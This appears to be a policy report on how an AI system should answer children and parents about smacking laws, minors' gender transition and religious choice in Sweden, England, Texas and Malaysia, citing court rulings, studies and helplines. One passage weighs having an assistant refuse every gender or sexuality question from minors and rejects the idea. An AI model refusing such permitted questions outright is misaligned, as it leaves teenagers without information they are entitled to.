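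At 14, children whose mothers had ever reported smacking had 35% higher odds of having hit, pushed or shoved someone. The increase in chance is smaller than 35%, although Heilmann and colleagues describe it as a 35% higher chance. If 30% of the other children had hit someone, 35% higher odds would mean a figure of about 37%. The links were weaker at 17.

These results do not prove that smacking caused the differences. Children who are harder to manage may be smacked more often and also do worse at school for other reasons. The exam analysis did not adjust for early behaviour, because the researchers thought that smacking affects exam results partly by making behaviour worse. They also tested which came first. In the main analysis, girls who behaved worse at three were smacked more at five. Among boys, more smacking at five predicted less kind and helpful behaviour at seven. More smacking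 at five also predicted more aggression and other conduct problems at seven, but only when the team restricted the data to children with complete records. The exam and teenage figures group mothers who smacked once or twice a year with those who smacked every day, so they cannot show what an occasional smack does.

Critics raise similar objections to the research as a whole. The American psychologist Robert Larzelere argues that badly behaved children receive more of every kind of discipline, so grounding and time-out can also appear harmful in this sort of study. A fairer test would compare smacking with other responses to the same misbehaviour. Christopher Ferguson, another psychologist, pooled long-term studies in 2013 and found that the links became very small once he took earlier behaviour into account. The WHO's claim that no study has found a benefit goes slightly too far. In small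 clinical trials in the 1980s, a mild spank made defiant young children stay in time-out, though a short spell alone in a room worked about as well.

Supporters of a ban reply that better study designs support the same conclusion. The BMJ editorial *Physical punishment of children* (Heilmann, Holland and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which differences in how harshly parents treated two twins predicted differences in the twins' antisocial behaviour. Twins share a home and many or all of their genes, so these shared factors cannot easily explain the result. But harsh parenting covers more than smacking, and a twin who behaves worse may also provoke harsher treatment. The editorial also reports that three-quarters of physical abuse cases in a Canadian review began as physical punishment. That is a good reason to worry about escalation, but it doesn't show what share of parents who smack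 go on to injure a child.

The main sources are not fully independent of one another. Two of the WHO report's four writers, Sonia Vohito and Bess Herbert, have worked for End Corporal Punishment. Elizabeth Gershoff, a leading researcher in the field, reviewed the WHO report and co-wrote the BMJ editorial. The UCL team states that it supports a ban, and registered its analysis plans in advance to limit bias.

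The evidence seems to hold across countries. Heilmann and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 189 studies from 92 low- and middle-income countries, which linked physical punishment to similar problems in every region. An earlier study of six countries by Jennifer Lansford and colleagues found that physical discipline was still linked with aggression and anxiety where it was common, though less strongly.

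An assistant can therefore tell any parent that smacking has no proven lasting benefit, that other methods can work as well, and that frequent or severe hitting is more worrying than a rare smack. It should not tell a parent that one smack will damage a child, because these studies cannot support that claim.

### Whether bans work and what they cost parents

The evidence that bans reduce hitting is weaker than the evidence that hitting is harmful. WHO reports a comparison of 24 mostly low- and middle-income countries between 2004 and 2022 that found no consistent link between bans and trends in corporal punishment. The share of parents using corporal punishment rose from 52% to 64% between two surveys in Nepal, which introduced a ban in 2018, and fell from 73% to 58% in Jamaica, which has no full ban. Corporal punishment fell in all ten high-income countries covered by another study, but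 in some, including Sweden, it began falling before the ban.

The same difficulty arises in the UK. Welsh Government research found that the share of parents who reported using physical punishment at least once in a while fell from 44% in 2012 to 24% in 2022. It found no difference between the four UK countries, although Scotland's ban came late in that period and Wales's at the end.

The BMJ editorial is more positive. It cites a comparison of 88 countries in which those with bans had 31% lower rates of physical aggression among young people. But countries that pass bans probably also differ in many other ways that affect how much teenagers fight. WHO accepts that bans do not always reduce hitting quickly and that families need other support. It adds that reported rates sometimes rise after a ban because more people recognise and report hitting.

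Opponents also argue that a ban makes criminals of ordinary parents and wastes the time of people who should be protecting children in real danger. In The Christian Institute's *NI avoids criminalising ‘reasonable parenting decisions’*, deputy director Simon Calvert argues that a ban in Northern Ireland would deprive vulnerable children of the care they need. The institute also says the Scottish government's assessment of its ban is long overdue.

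In the first three years of Wales's ban on physical punishment, there were fewer than five prosecutions of parents and no convictions. The police can instead refer a parent to a parenting course, and they make about 100 such referrals a year. Of the parents who took the course, 95% reported more confidence or better behaviour from their children. But a police visit can frighten a family even when it leads only to a parenting course.

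Many people seem to want a limit on force without wanting parents convicted. Outlook India's *Fewer And Fewer Parents Will Smack Their Children, But It's Still Legal* describes a survey of 1,662 adults in Queensland, Australia, about a mother who punishes her 11-year-old for swearing and refusing to hand over a phone. If she slapped the child's thigh without leaving a mark, 22% thought a court should find her guilty of assault. The share rose to 37% if she used a wooden spoon, 47% if a slap left a bruise and 57% if she slapped the child's face. Even those who thought her guilty preferred education to punishment.

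### What to tell the father

None of these laws specifies in numbers how much force is permitted, so nobody can tell the father how hard he may smack. The assistant can tell him what his local law is and when it would be dangerous for him to rely on it. The table gives the short legal answer for him and for the girl in Message 2, whose father hit her with a belt.

| Place | Smacking a six-year-old | Hitting a 14-year-old with a belt | Help for the girl |
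|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Unlawful at any level | Unlawful, and normally a criminal assault | 112 in an emergency, or the children's helpline Bris on 116 111 |
| England | A parent may have a defence if the smack leaves no more than brief redness | No defence if it causes a bruise or cut; otherwise a court decides whether it was reasonable | 999 in an emergency, or Childline on 0800 1111 |
| Texas | Lawful if reasonable and for discipline | Depends on the injury and the risk of harm | 911 in an emergency, or the Texas Abuse Hotline on 1-800-252-5400 |
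| Malaysia | No ban, but injuring the child can be an offence | The Penal Code's exemption stops at 12, and a bruise or cut can count as abuse | 999 in an emergency, or Talian Kasih on 15999 |

In Sweden the assistant can briefly say that he may not smack the child and suggest some things that work better. In England it should explain that the law allows a defence only for very light force, and that he would have to rely on a court agreeing with him. The assistant also needs to know that he is in England, but his internet connection may show only that he is in the United Kingdom, and the same smack is illegal in Wales and Scotland. If the assistant cannot tell, it can ask, or give the answer for each country in a sentence. The law of the place where he smacks the child normally applies, so a Texan family on holiday in Wales comes under the Welsh ban.

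In Texas and Malaysia, the assistant should not pretend that a reasonable smack is illegal. A father can look up the law in a minute, and if he catches the assistant misleading him, he has little reason to believe what it tells him about the effects of smacking. Some child-safety advocates might still prefer the assistant not to mention that smacking is legal, because he may take it as encouragement.

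The rest of the reply should be the same in all four places. It should briefly tell him what the research shows and then ask what the child has been doing, because a father who asks this question usually wants to solve a problem. It can suggest clear rules, praise for good behaviour, a short time-out or the loss of a privilege. Many parents want this kind of help. In a 2015 American survey cited by WHO, 30% of parents agreed that they spanked even though they did not feel okay about it, and 69% said they would use more positive methods if they knew about them.

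A parent who believes in physical discipline may find this patronising, because he asked about the law, and in Texas the decision is his. His objection is fair if the assistant lectures him, refuses to answer until he agrees, or treats him as an abuser. It is weaker if the assistant answers his question first and mentions the evidence once, as a family doctor might.

He may reply that he intends to smack anyway and ask how to do it safely. The assistant can tell him never to hit the head, shake the child, use an object or hit in anger, since those warnings reduce the chance of serious injury. It should not recommend a technique or an amount of force. In Sweden that would help him break the law. Where the law allows some smacking, it would encourage him to aim for a legal limit that he cannot measure and that a court may set lower than he expects.

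### What to tell the girl

The line between discipline and abuse varies from place to place and has changed over time. In the 1990s an English jury acquitted a man who had beaten his nine-year-old stepson with a garden cane. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1998 that English law had failed to protect the boy, and the 2004 Act later narrowed the defence. In Texas, the state attorney general has advised parents that hitting a child with a belt is unlikely to count as abuse if it causes no injury. Sweden's ban applies whether or not the belt leaves a mark.

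Countries that allow physical discipline still treat serious violence as abuse. The Straits Times' *When tough love crosses the line to child abuse* reports that Singapore recorded 1,917 new high-risk child abuse cases in 2025, many of them involving excessive force used as discipline. The four legal systems therefore differ much less when a child describes an injury than they do over a light smack.

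The girl has not said whether she is injured or whether her father is still angry with her, and both matter more than which country she is in. The assistant should ask whether she is safe now, where the belt hit her, and whether she has cuts, swelling, severe pain or a head injury. If she is in immediate danger or badly hurt, it should give her the local emergency number first. Otherwise it should tell her that being hit is not her fault, and help her choose an adult who can protect her, such as a relative, a teacher or a school nurse. It should also offer a children's helpline. For Britain, the NSPCC's *Most parents believe physical punishment of children crosses the line* lists Childline as a free, confidential service for anyone under 18.

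The usual advice to talk to a parent could send her back to her father, and her mother may not be safe to tell either. The assistant should ask who she trusts before suggesting anyone to tell. It should not promise her that what she has written will stay private, because the company may have a duty or policy to report it.

She may ask whether what her father did was legal. The assistant should answer truthfully for the place she is in, but it shouldn't make her work out the law before she asks for help. In Sweden it can tell her that hitting her was illegal, and that asking for help does not automatically mean her father will go to prison, since some children stay silent because they fear that. In Texas it can explain that parents may use reasonable physical discipline, that the law does not allow them to injure a child seriously, and that the people on the hotline can help her even if she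 isn't sure which this was. Telling her only that Texas allows physical discipline would be partly true but could persuade her that nobody will help.

The harder case is a child who reports one light smack, no injury and no fear of the parent. In Sweden, an assistant can explain that the law forbids smacking and suggest someone to talk to. In Texas, sending every such child to an abuse hotline could start an investigation of a parent who has done nothing unlawful. An assistant there can ask whether it happens often, whether it ever leaves marks and whether the child feels safe at home, and suggest the hotline if any answer is worrying. These questions are just as useful in Sweden, because the answers usually matter more than the fact that a single smack is unlawful.

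## How do laws on minors' gender choices pull an assistant in opposite directions?

The 15-year-old pupil in Message 3 wants to use a new name and new pronouns at school, which clinicians call social transition. It involves no medicine and usually no paperwork, but public debate often confuses it with three matters that the law treats separately: medical treatment, a change of legal name or sex, and what other people may tell a minor about gender. A country can be strict on one and relaxed on another, so an assistant that only knows whether a country is "liberal" or "conservative" will get some answers wrong. Sweden, for example, has made medical treatment rare for under-18s, yet in 2025 it lowered the age for changing legal sex from 18 to 16.

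### Medical treatment

Puberty blockers pause the physical changes of puberty. Oestrogen or testosterone then gives the patient some features of the other sex, and some of these effects are permanent. Doctors prescribe both treatments for gender dysphoria, the distress a person may feel when their gender identity does not match their sex.

The United Kingdom's health service stopped routinely prescribing puberty blockers to under-18s with gender dysphoria in March 2024. The government then banned new private prescriptions, and in December 2024 it made the ban indefinite, with a review due in 2027. Doctors may still use the same drugs for children who enter puberty too early. Sweden has no statutory ban, but since 2022 its National Board of Health and Welfare has told doctors to reserve blockers and hormones for exceptional cases and research. Germany allows treatment, and a 2025 guideline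 from German, Austrian and Swiss medical societies lets specialists prescribe blockers or hormones after assessing each patient, with no fixed minimum age.

In the United States, the law depends on the state. More than 20 states had banned gender-transition treatment for minors by June 2025, according to *Supreme Court Says the Constitution Does Not Second-Guess the People* (Jipping, 2025), an opinion piece that supports the bans. Tennessee's law forbids healthcare providers to give minors puberty blockers or hormones so that they can live as a gender that differs from their sex, but it allows the same drugs for other conditions.

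Families challenged the Tennessee law under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, arguing that it discriminates by sex because a boy may take testosterone to develop as a boy but a girl may not take it to live as a boy. Six U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), holding that the law sorts patients by age and by the medical use of the drug, so Tennessee needed only a rational reason for it. Chief Justice John Roberts found that reason in an "ongoing debate among medical experts" (quoted in CAFE's *SCOTUS upholds ban on gender affirming care for transgender minors*). The three dissenters thought the law did classify by sex and should face stricter review.

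*Skrmetti* lets states ban treatment but does not require them to. It also did not decide whether a ban violates parents' rights. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Skrmetti* notes that arguments under the due process clause, the source of those rights, were not before the Court. Three federal appeals courts had already rejected those arguments.

Texas has banned gender-transition treatment for under-18s since September 2023, although its constitution now calls control over a child's upbringing a fundamental right. A Texas mother cannot consent to hormones even if her daughter wants them and a doctor recommends them. Supporters of the ban say that parental authority has never included choosing a harmful treatment, and that a child cannot understand what it means to give up fertility. Opponents say the state respects parents' decisions only when it agrees with them. The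 Texas Supreme Court sided with the state in 2024, but voters have since approved Proposition 15, which added the parental right to the constitution, so a parent could challenge the ban again.

### What the evidence shows

England's restrictions followed a 2024 review by Hilary Cass, a paediatrician, commissioned by NHS England. Researchers at the University of York examined the existing studies for the review. They rated only one of 50 studies of puberty blockers as high quality, and could draw no firm conclusion about the drugs' effect on dysphoria or mental health. They found signs that blockers slow the normal growth in bone density. They also found some evidence of better mental health in the first year of hormone treatment, mostly from studies with no comparison group.

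A large American study has the same limitation. Diane Chen and colleagues followed 315 people aged 12 to 20 for two years after they began hormones. On average, their depression and anxiety fell and their satisfaction with life rose, but two participants died by suicide. The study had no similar group who took no hormones, so nobody can say how much the treatment contributed to the improvements or the deaths.

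Doctors who agree about the studies can still disagree about what to do, because weak evidence of benefit doesn't show that a treatment fails. Those who support access, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, point out that waiting also has permanent effects, since puberty continues. Those who favour restriction reply that doctors should not give drugs with known risks to healthy adolescents outside research. Both sides would want an assistant to tell a 15-year-old that the long-term effects remain uncertain.

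The pupil is asking about social transition, and the evidence on that is also thin. The York team found no clear effect on mental health in either direction. Kristina Olson and colleagues followed 317 North American children who had socially transitioned, at an average age of about six and a half, and found that 94% still identified as transgender boys or girls about five years later. Critics worry that the transition itself makes the identity harder to leave behind, but the result would also be expected if most families had judged their children correctly. The study cannot separate the two explanations. Its children were also much younger than our pupil when they changed their names.

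### Changing a name or legal sex

Germany has let people change their registered sex and first names by declaration since November 2024. Parents make the declaration for a child under 14. From 14, the child makes it with the parents' consent. If the parents refuse, a family court can consent instead, unless the change would be against the child's best interests. Under Spain's 2023 law, people can apply on their own from 16. Applicants aged 14 or 15 need their parents' support, and those aged 12 or 13 need a judge's approval. Both laws give children more say as they get older, which resembles the Convention's idea of evolving capacities.

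Sweden's law, in force since July 2025, is more cautious. A 16- or 17-year-old needs their guardians' consent, an assessment by a doctor or psychologist, and official approval. England and Wales issue gender recognition certificates only to adults. Hungary ended legal changes of sex in 2020 by making the sex recorded in its register permanent. Russia banned legal change and medical transition in 2023, with an exception for congenital conditions.

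Changing a name is often easier than changing legal sex. A 16-year-old in England can change their name alone by deed poll, a signed declaration, without saying anything about gender. An assistant that treats name and sex changes as one procedure could wrongly tell that teenager to wait two years to change their name.

### Laws on what people may tell a minor

An assistant can report rules about age and treatment as facts. Laws about speech are harder for a company to handle, because they conflict with one another and some may apply to the assistant's own replies.

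One group of laws forbids conversion practices, meaning efforts to change or suppress a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. In 2022, Canada made it a crime to provide them to adults or children, with a maximum sentence of five years. Germany has banned them for minors since 2020. The Australian state of Victoria has the broadest law of the three, which covers prayer, counselling and referrals even if the person agreed to them.

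Other countries forbid "promoting" homosexuality or gender change to minors. In 2021, Hungary banned giving under-18s content that promotes or portrays homosexuality, sex change, or a gender identity that differs from sex at birth. In 2023, officials fined a bookshop chain for selling a graphic novel about gay teenagers without sealed wrapping. The European Commission challenged the law in the EU's Court of Justice, and the court's adviser concluded in June 2025 that it violates EU law. Russia first banned such "propaganda" to minors in 2013. It extended the ban to all ages in 2022 and added a separate offence of giving minors information that could make them want to change sex.

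Supporters of a conversion ban say it protects young people from adults who teach them to be ashamed of who they are. Supporters of a promotion ban say that children are impressionable, that parents should be the ones to explain sexuality and gender, and that the state should keep activists and companies out of it. Each side also sees the other's law as censorship.

### *Chiles v. Salazar*

The US Supreme Court has ruled on this dispute in a case about a therapist. More than two dozen American states have full or partial bans on conversion therapy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling*. Colorado's 2019 law barred licensed mental health professionals from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Violators faced penalties of up to $5,000 and the possible loss of their licence, according to CBS News' *Supreme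 Court rules against Colorado's conversion therapy ban on First Amendment grounds*. The law expressly allowed therapists to offer acceptance and support, and to help people undergoing gender transition.

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado Springs who treats clients only by talking with them. She said that some of her young clients wanted to reduce same-sex attraction or feel in harmony with their bodies, and that the law stopped her from helping them. She did not object to the ban on physical methods such as electric shocks. The lower courts ruled against her because they saw the law as regulating professional conduct and affecting speech only incidentally.

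The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Chiles v. Salazar* on 31 March 2026, by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that Chiles only speaks, and that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it treatment. He also found that the law favored one view, because if a gay teenager asked for help, Chiles could help him accept his orientation but not try to change it. American courts call this viewpoint discrimination and almost never allow it. Colorado would therefore have to meet strict scrutiny, the same demanding test as in Indiana's parental-rights law.

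Colorado relied on the medical consensus that conversion therapy is harmful. Gorsuch replied that the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. He argued that Colorado's reasoning would have allowed a state at the time to punish counsellors who told gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that the law discriminated by viewpoint. She wrote that a law banning therapy that affirms a minor's identity would fail for the same reason. But she thought a law that restricted therapists' speech without favouring a side would raise a "different and more difficult question". Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, thinks the two liberal justices feared a win for Colorado would let conservative states ban supportive therapy, according to Davis Vanguard's *Supreme Court Reverses Ruling Upholding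 Colorado Conversion Therapy Ban, Experts Question Decision* (2026).

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented alone. She argued that states have long set standards for medical care, and that those standards still apply when a practitioner delivers treatment in words. Chiles could still praise conversion therapy in public and to her clients, but she could not perform it on a child. Jackson cited the American Psychological Association's findings that no therapy in childhood has been shown to alter adult sexual orientation, and that former patients report depression, self-hatred and suicidal thoughts. Many of these reports are retrospective, which makes cause hard to establish, but there is no evidence of benefit. Jackson feared that states could no longer discipline a therapist whose words harm patients. She also compared the law to malpractice suits, which have long held doctors to a standard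 of care. Gorsuch rejected the comparison because a malpractice claim succeeds only if the patient proves an injury, while Colorado could punish a counsellor without that proof.

Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* accuses the Court of inconsistency for letting a state reject the majority medical view in *Skrmetti* but ruling against a state that followed it in *Chiles*. A defender of both rulings can reply that *Skrmetti* concerned drugs and *Chiles* concerned speech, which the Constitution specially protects. That reply does not answer the article's other criticism, that neither ruling treats the child as someone with rights of their own. A court applying the Convention would have had to consider the child's interests and views as well as those of the therapist and the state.

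The justices left the lower courts to apply the stricter test to Colorado's law rather than striking it down themselves, though Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*, reads the opinion as a strong hint that the law would fail. On 27 May, the federal appeals court in Denver sent the case back to the trial court over the objection of Judge Harris Hartz, who wanted to decide it at once in Chiles's favour. The two sides then reached an agreement, and on 2 June a judge approved an order that stops the state from enforcing the law against Chiles's talk therapy until the case ends (Colorado Politics, *Judge approves injunction for Colorado Springs counselor after SCOTUS rules*, 2026).

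Colorado rewrote its law along the lines Kagan had suggested. Since 1 July 2026 it has forbidden licensed therapists to direct a patient towards any "predetermined" sexual orientation or gender identity, according to the sponsors' announcement in EIN Presswire's *“Conversion Therapy” Accountability Bill Signed Into Law*. The Advocate's *Colorado quickly rewrites & passes new conversion therapy ban* explains that therapists may not steer a minor towards or away from being gay or transgender. Bans elsewhere are also in doubt. Gryboski (2026) reports in *Appeals court overturns ruling in favor of 'conversion therapy' ban* that another appeals court revived a challenge to the bans in Kansas City and Jackson County, Missouri. In August a federal court reopened a therapist's case against Washington state's ban, according to Christianity Daily's *Washington Therapist’s Case Against Counseling Ban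 Reopened After Supreme Court Decision*.

### Do these laws reach an assistant?

Colorado's old and new laws apply to licensed professionals, and an assistant has no licence. The state conceded in the Supreme Court that "life coaches" and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give, so an assistant presumably could too. *Chiles* therefore changes little about what a company may let its assistant tell a child in Colorado. The ruling matters more for future laws, because the industry group NetChoice already argues that it also protects AI output. That claim depends on whether AI output counts as protected speech.

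Canada's Criminal Code applies its conversion therapy offences to "everyone", including organisations, and not only to professionals. It defines conversion therapy as a practice, treatment or service designed to change or repress a person's sexual orientation, gender identity or gender expression. The definition excludes the exploration of identity, provided it does not assume that one outcome is better. The offender must also act knowingly. One bad reply from a general-purpose assistant would hardly qualify, but a company that built a chatbot to talk teenagers out of being gay could well commit the offence. Knowingly promoting or advertising conversion therapy is also a crime, so a company that knew its assistant was recommending such services and did nothing would be taking a legal risk.

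Section 2 of the German statute forbids anyone to carry out a conversion treatment on a minor. A conversation with an assistant may not count as a "treatment", and German criminal law punishes only individuals. Section 3 is more likely to be a problem. It forbids advertising, offering or arranging such treatment. For minors, this ban applies even in private, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €30,000. An assistant that gives a 15-year-old boy the address of a clinic that promises to make him heterosexual comes close to what section 3 forbids.

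Victoria's law comes closest to covering a conversation with an assistant. Section 5 applies to any "practice or conduct" directed at a person because of their orientation or gender identity, if its purpose is to change or suppress that orientation or identity, or to persuade the person to do so. The conduct can take place online. If a girl asks an assistant for daily exercises to stop her being attracted to girls, and it writes them, her consent is no defence. It is less clear whose purpose counts, because a court would not recognise a model as having one, and the company probably didn't intend the reply. The criminal offences also require an injury. A complaint to the state's human rights commission seems more likely than a prosecution.

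The Hungarian and Russian laws are much easier to apply to an assistant because they regulate content, whatever the speaker's profession or purpose. Hungary's 2021 text forbids making content that merely "portrays" a change of sex available to minors, so an assistant could violate it by giving a minor a neutral explanation of German law. Russia's rule depends on whether the information could make a minor want to change sex, which a company cannot predict. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their assistants in Russia, so Hungary's law matters more to them in practice, though they would need to check whether it is still in force.

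### Is there a direct conflict?

None of these laws requires an assistant to say something that another forbids. Under the Hungarian text, it may be unlawful to tell a child "You can ask people to call you by a different name." Germany lets a company say this but does not require it. Saying "I can help you stop being attracted to boys" is risky in Victoria, while Texas allows it but does not require it.

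A company could therefore obey all of these laws by having its assistant refuse to discuss gender or sexuality with any minor, in any country. But Hungarian and Russian law would then determine what the assistant can tell a teenager in Stockholm, and the pupil in Message 3 would have to look for answers elsewhere. The refusal would most affect gay and bisexual teenagers, who the Australian survey found are more likely than others to raise such matters with an AI tool. Adapting answers to each country avoids this, but the assistant may then have to withhold facts from a child in Hungary that it would give a child in neighbouring Austria.

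In most countries, an assistant can satisfy the conversion laws and serve the pupil well by giving accurate facts, letting the pupil explore the question, and not pushing towards any outcome. Canada's exception and Colorado's new definition describe almost exactly this approach. Some people on both sides will still object. Supporters of affirmation may think that neutrality sounds like doubt to a teenager who already feels alone. Many religious parents believe that sex is given and not chosen, so to them an assistant takes a side by treating the matter as open.

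### What to tell the pupil

The pupil needs to know what a 15-year-old can do. The table gives the short answer for each place.

| Place | New name and pronouns at school | Official name or legal sex | Blockers or hormones at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | No law forbids it; ask the school | Guardians apply for a new name; legal sex from 16, with their consent | Only in exceptional cases or research |
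| England | The school decides, under government guidance that urges caution | Name by deed poll alone from 16; legal sex from 18 | No new prescriptions of blockers; no NHS hormones at 15 |
| Texas | State law bars public school staff from helping, even with information | A parent must ask a court to change the name; state agencies do not change the recorded sex | Illegal |
| Malaysia | No right to it; schools generally use the registered name | A parent would normally apply for a new name; changing the recorded sex is close to impossible | No specific ban, but hardly available |

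A 2025 Texas statute requires school districts to forbid their employees to assist a pupil's social transition, including by giving information about it. A teacher who explains how other pupils have handled a change of name could face discipline. The statute does not bind an assistant on the pupil's own phone, so that assistant can explain the rule and add that friends may use whatever name they like. A district that provides the assistant may well tell the operator to block the subject.

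In Malaysia, the legal risk depends on the pupil's religion. State Islamic laws make it an offence for a Muslim man to dress as a woman in public, and some also punish Muslim women who dress as men, but these laws do not apply to non-Muslims. The assistant should mention the risk before it suggests any public step, and it can give the rule for each group instead of asking the pupil's religion. Malaysia's religious authorities also run programmes that encourage gay and transgender Muslims to change. If the pupil asks, the assistant can say that these programmes exist and that there is a lack of evidence that such efforts work.

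In every country, the assistant should answer the question about names and pronouns before it mentions medicine, since the pupil did not ask about treatment and may never want it. It can add that some people who try a new name keep it and others don't, and that the pupil doesn't have to decide now. If the pupil sounds desperate or afraid of someone at home, the assistant should address that before any legal detail.

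The pupil also doesn't want the parents to know, but the assistant should not promise that the school will keep the secret. American courts have not settled what schools owe parents in such cases. On 3 December 2026, in *Willey v. Sweetwater County School District #1 Board of Trustees*, the Tenth Circuit relied on *Mirabelli v. Bonta* to let part of a Wyoming mother's claim against a school's pronoun policy go ahead.

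## Who decides a minor's religion, and what may an assistant say about it?

The boy in Message 4 is 15, no longer believes in his family's religion, and asks whether he must attend worship. In Germany, he could choose his own religion from age 14. In Malaysia, his parents would choose it until he turned 18, and if the family were Muslim, he might also break state law by not going to the mosque.

### What Article 14 leaves open

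Article 14 of the Convention requires states to respect "the right of the child to freedom of thought, conscience and religion" and the right and duty of parents to direct the child in using that freedom, in line with the child's evolving capacities. A state may limit the practice of a religion only by law and only where necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights.

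The article does not mention changing religion. An early draft included the freedom to choose a religion, but the drafters dropped it after several Muslim states objected. The article also does not settle what should happen when a mature child and the parents disagree. On one reading, the freedom is the child's and the parents only help the child use it, so they have less say as the child gets older. On the other, religion is part of how a family brings up a child, and the child's freedom has to fit within that upbringing.

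Governments have formally adopted both readings in their statements on the Convention, which the Dutch government's treaty database reproduces. The Netherlands holds that children may choose a religion as soon as they are mature enough, and Belgium also reads the article as including a right to choose. The Holy See interprets the Convention in a way that safeguards "the primary and inalienable rights of parents", including over religion. Poland wants children to exercise their rights "with respect for parental authority". The older UN treaty on civil and political rights doesn't settle the matter, because it protects both the freedom to adopt a religion and the liberty of parents to educate their children in their own convictions.

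Other states refused to accept some or all of Article 14. Iraq objected that letting a child change religion "runs counter to the provisions of the Islamic Shariah". The Maldives said that under its constitution and laws "all Maldivians should be Muslims". Jordan and Somalia do not consider themselves bound by the article, while Malaysia accepts it only where it agrees with Malaysian law and policy. Some countries have softened their positions slightly. Morocco replaced its reservation with a declaration that parents owe their children religious guidance. In 2009 Qatar withdrew most of its general reservation but kept it for Article 14 and the article on discrimination.

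The Convention forbids reservations that are incompatible with its object and purpose, and many governments think these reservations are. Finland called Malaysia's "devoid of legal effect" in 1996. In 2016, Latvia objected to Somalia's, arguing that Article 14 forms the very basis of the Convention, and Sweden, Switzerland and Hungary objected too. But the objecting states still treat Malaysia and Somalia as parties to the Convention, no international court has ruled on who is right, and Finland's objection has no practical use for a child in Malaysia.

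### Ages of religious choice

Germany has the most detailed rules. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über die religiöse Kindererziehung* (1921), an act on the religious upbringing of children, lets the parents decide together at first. If they take a dispute to the family court, the judge must hear a child who has turned 10. From 12, nobody may bring the child up in a different faith against the child's will. From 14, the child decides and may leave a church or join one that the parents oppose. The same rules apply to non-religious worldviews.

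Other countries chose different ages. Lawbrary's *Swiss Civil Code* gives the Swiss age as 16. In Norway, people can join or leave a religious community on their own from 15, according to the rule as published by Den norske kirke, the Church of Norway. In Sweden, under the bill that Regeringen, the government, put to parliament, a child who has turned 12 cannot join or leave a religious community without consenting. The child can therefore refuse a change but cannot make one alone. Svenska kyrkan, the Church of Sweden, requires guardians to apply for anyone under 18 who joins other than by baptism, according to its membership rules, *29 kap. Kyrkotillhörighet*.

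Most of these rules concern which religion a child belongs to, but the boy asked about going to worship. Austria's supreme court considered almost the same question in the case of a boy who did not want to go to Jehovah's Witness meetings. It held that once a minor is old enough to choose a religion, which in Austria is also 14, attendance is entirely his own decision, so a judge could forbid the father to press him to go (OGH, 1986).

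Many religious parents would think this goes much too far. A 14-year-old might drop a faith after a quarrel or to please friends, and a father can't insist on an hour of prayer even though he can insist on homework. The usual answer is that a boy who leaves at 14 can return at 15, though a parent might doubt that he will.

### Malaysia and the Indira Gandhi case

Under Malaysia's Constitution, nobody has to take part in the worship of a religion other than their own. But under Article 12(4), a "parent or guardian" decides the religion of a person under 18. The first rule therefore doesn't protect a boy who has stopped believing, because his legal religion is still the one his parents chose.

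The most famous dispute about Article 12(4) was between M. Indira Gandhi, a Hindu kindergarten teacher in Ipoh, and K. Pathmanathan, who became a Muslim in 2009. They had three children. Malay Mail's *Indira Gandhi’s two children to their sister Prasana* (2026) describes how Pathmanathan snatched the youngest, 11-month-old Prasana, from the arms of her 12-year-old sister. He then used the children's birth certificates to convert all three to Islam without telling their mother. An Islamic court gave him custody, but a civil court gave it to her.

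The conversions mattered because Islamic courts have jurisdiction only over Muslims and a person registered as a Muslim in Malaysia can rarely stop being one. Precedent was also against Indira, because in the case of another mother, R. Subashini, the Federal Court had read "parent" to mean that one parent's permission was enough (Malay Mail, 2018).

In January 2018 five judges of the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest, unanimously cancelled the conversions. Justice Zainun Ali said the judges should not interpret the Constitution "literally or pedantically", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Both parents’ consent needed to change a child’s religion, says apex court* (2018). They read "parent" as "parents", so a spouse who converts cannot also convert the children without the other's consent. They also held that the civil courts decide such cases. The Sun (2022) reports that the Federal Court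 treated the point as settled when it came up again in 2022.

UNICEF welcomed the ruling as a defence of the child's best interests, in a statement carried by Free Malaysia Today's *Unicef* (2018). The ruling probably does protect children from being used by one parent against the other in a divorce. But it divides the decision between two adults and gives the child no part in it. If both parents agree, they can convert a 17-year-old who objects, at least under Article 12(4). German courts handle such disputes differently. In a ruling published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian legal database, the court gives one parent the power to choose the child's religion rather than choosing it itself, and it considers the child's own wishes among other things.

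Indira won in court but has not got her daughter Prasana back. Police still could not find the father in April 2026, although Indira's lawyer told the court he owned two cars and had withdrawn pension savings (Malay Mail's *‘Make sure there is an answer’* (2026)). Prasana turned 18 that month, which ended the authorities' duty to return her. On 24 August an appeal court refused to revive Indira's claim for 100 million ringgit against the police and the government, according to the Singaporean newspaper Tamil Murasu. Solhi (2026) writes in *'I would not recognise you on the street'* that Indira now hopes her daughter will come looking for her.

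### *Mahmoud v. Taylor*

American law on religious upbringing mostly concerns what public schools may do. In 2022 the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, added a group of storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its English lessons. One of them, *Prince & Knight*, is about a prince who falls in love with a knight, to the delight of his parents (Chalkbeat's *Maryland district must let parents opt kids out of lessons* (2025)). The board at first let families withdraw their children from these lessons but later stopped allowing it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Mahmoud v. Taylor*. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued.

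On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for the parents by six votes to three. Justice Samuel Alito relied heavily on *Yoder*, the Amish school case. He thought the books went beyond introducing children to different families by suggesting that it is hurtful to believe that gender follows from biological sex. He concluded that the parents were likely to prove that the board had burdened their religious freedom. Until the case ended, the board had to notify them before using the books and let their children miss the lesson.

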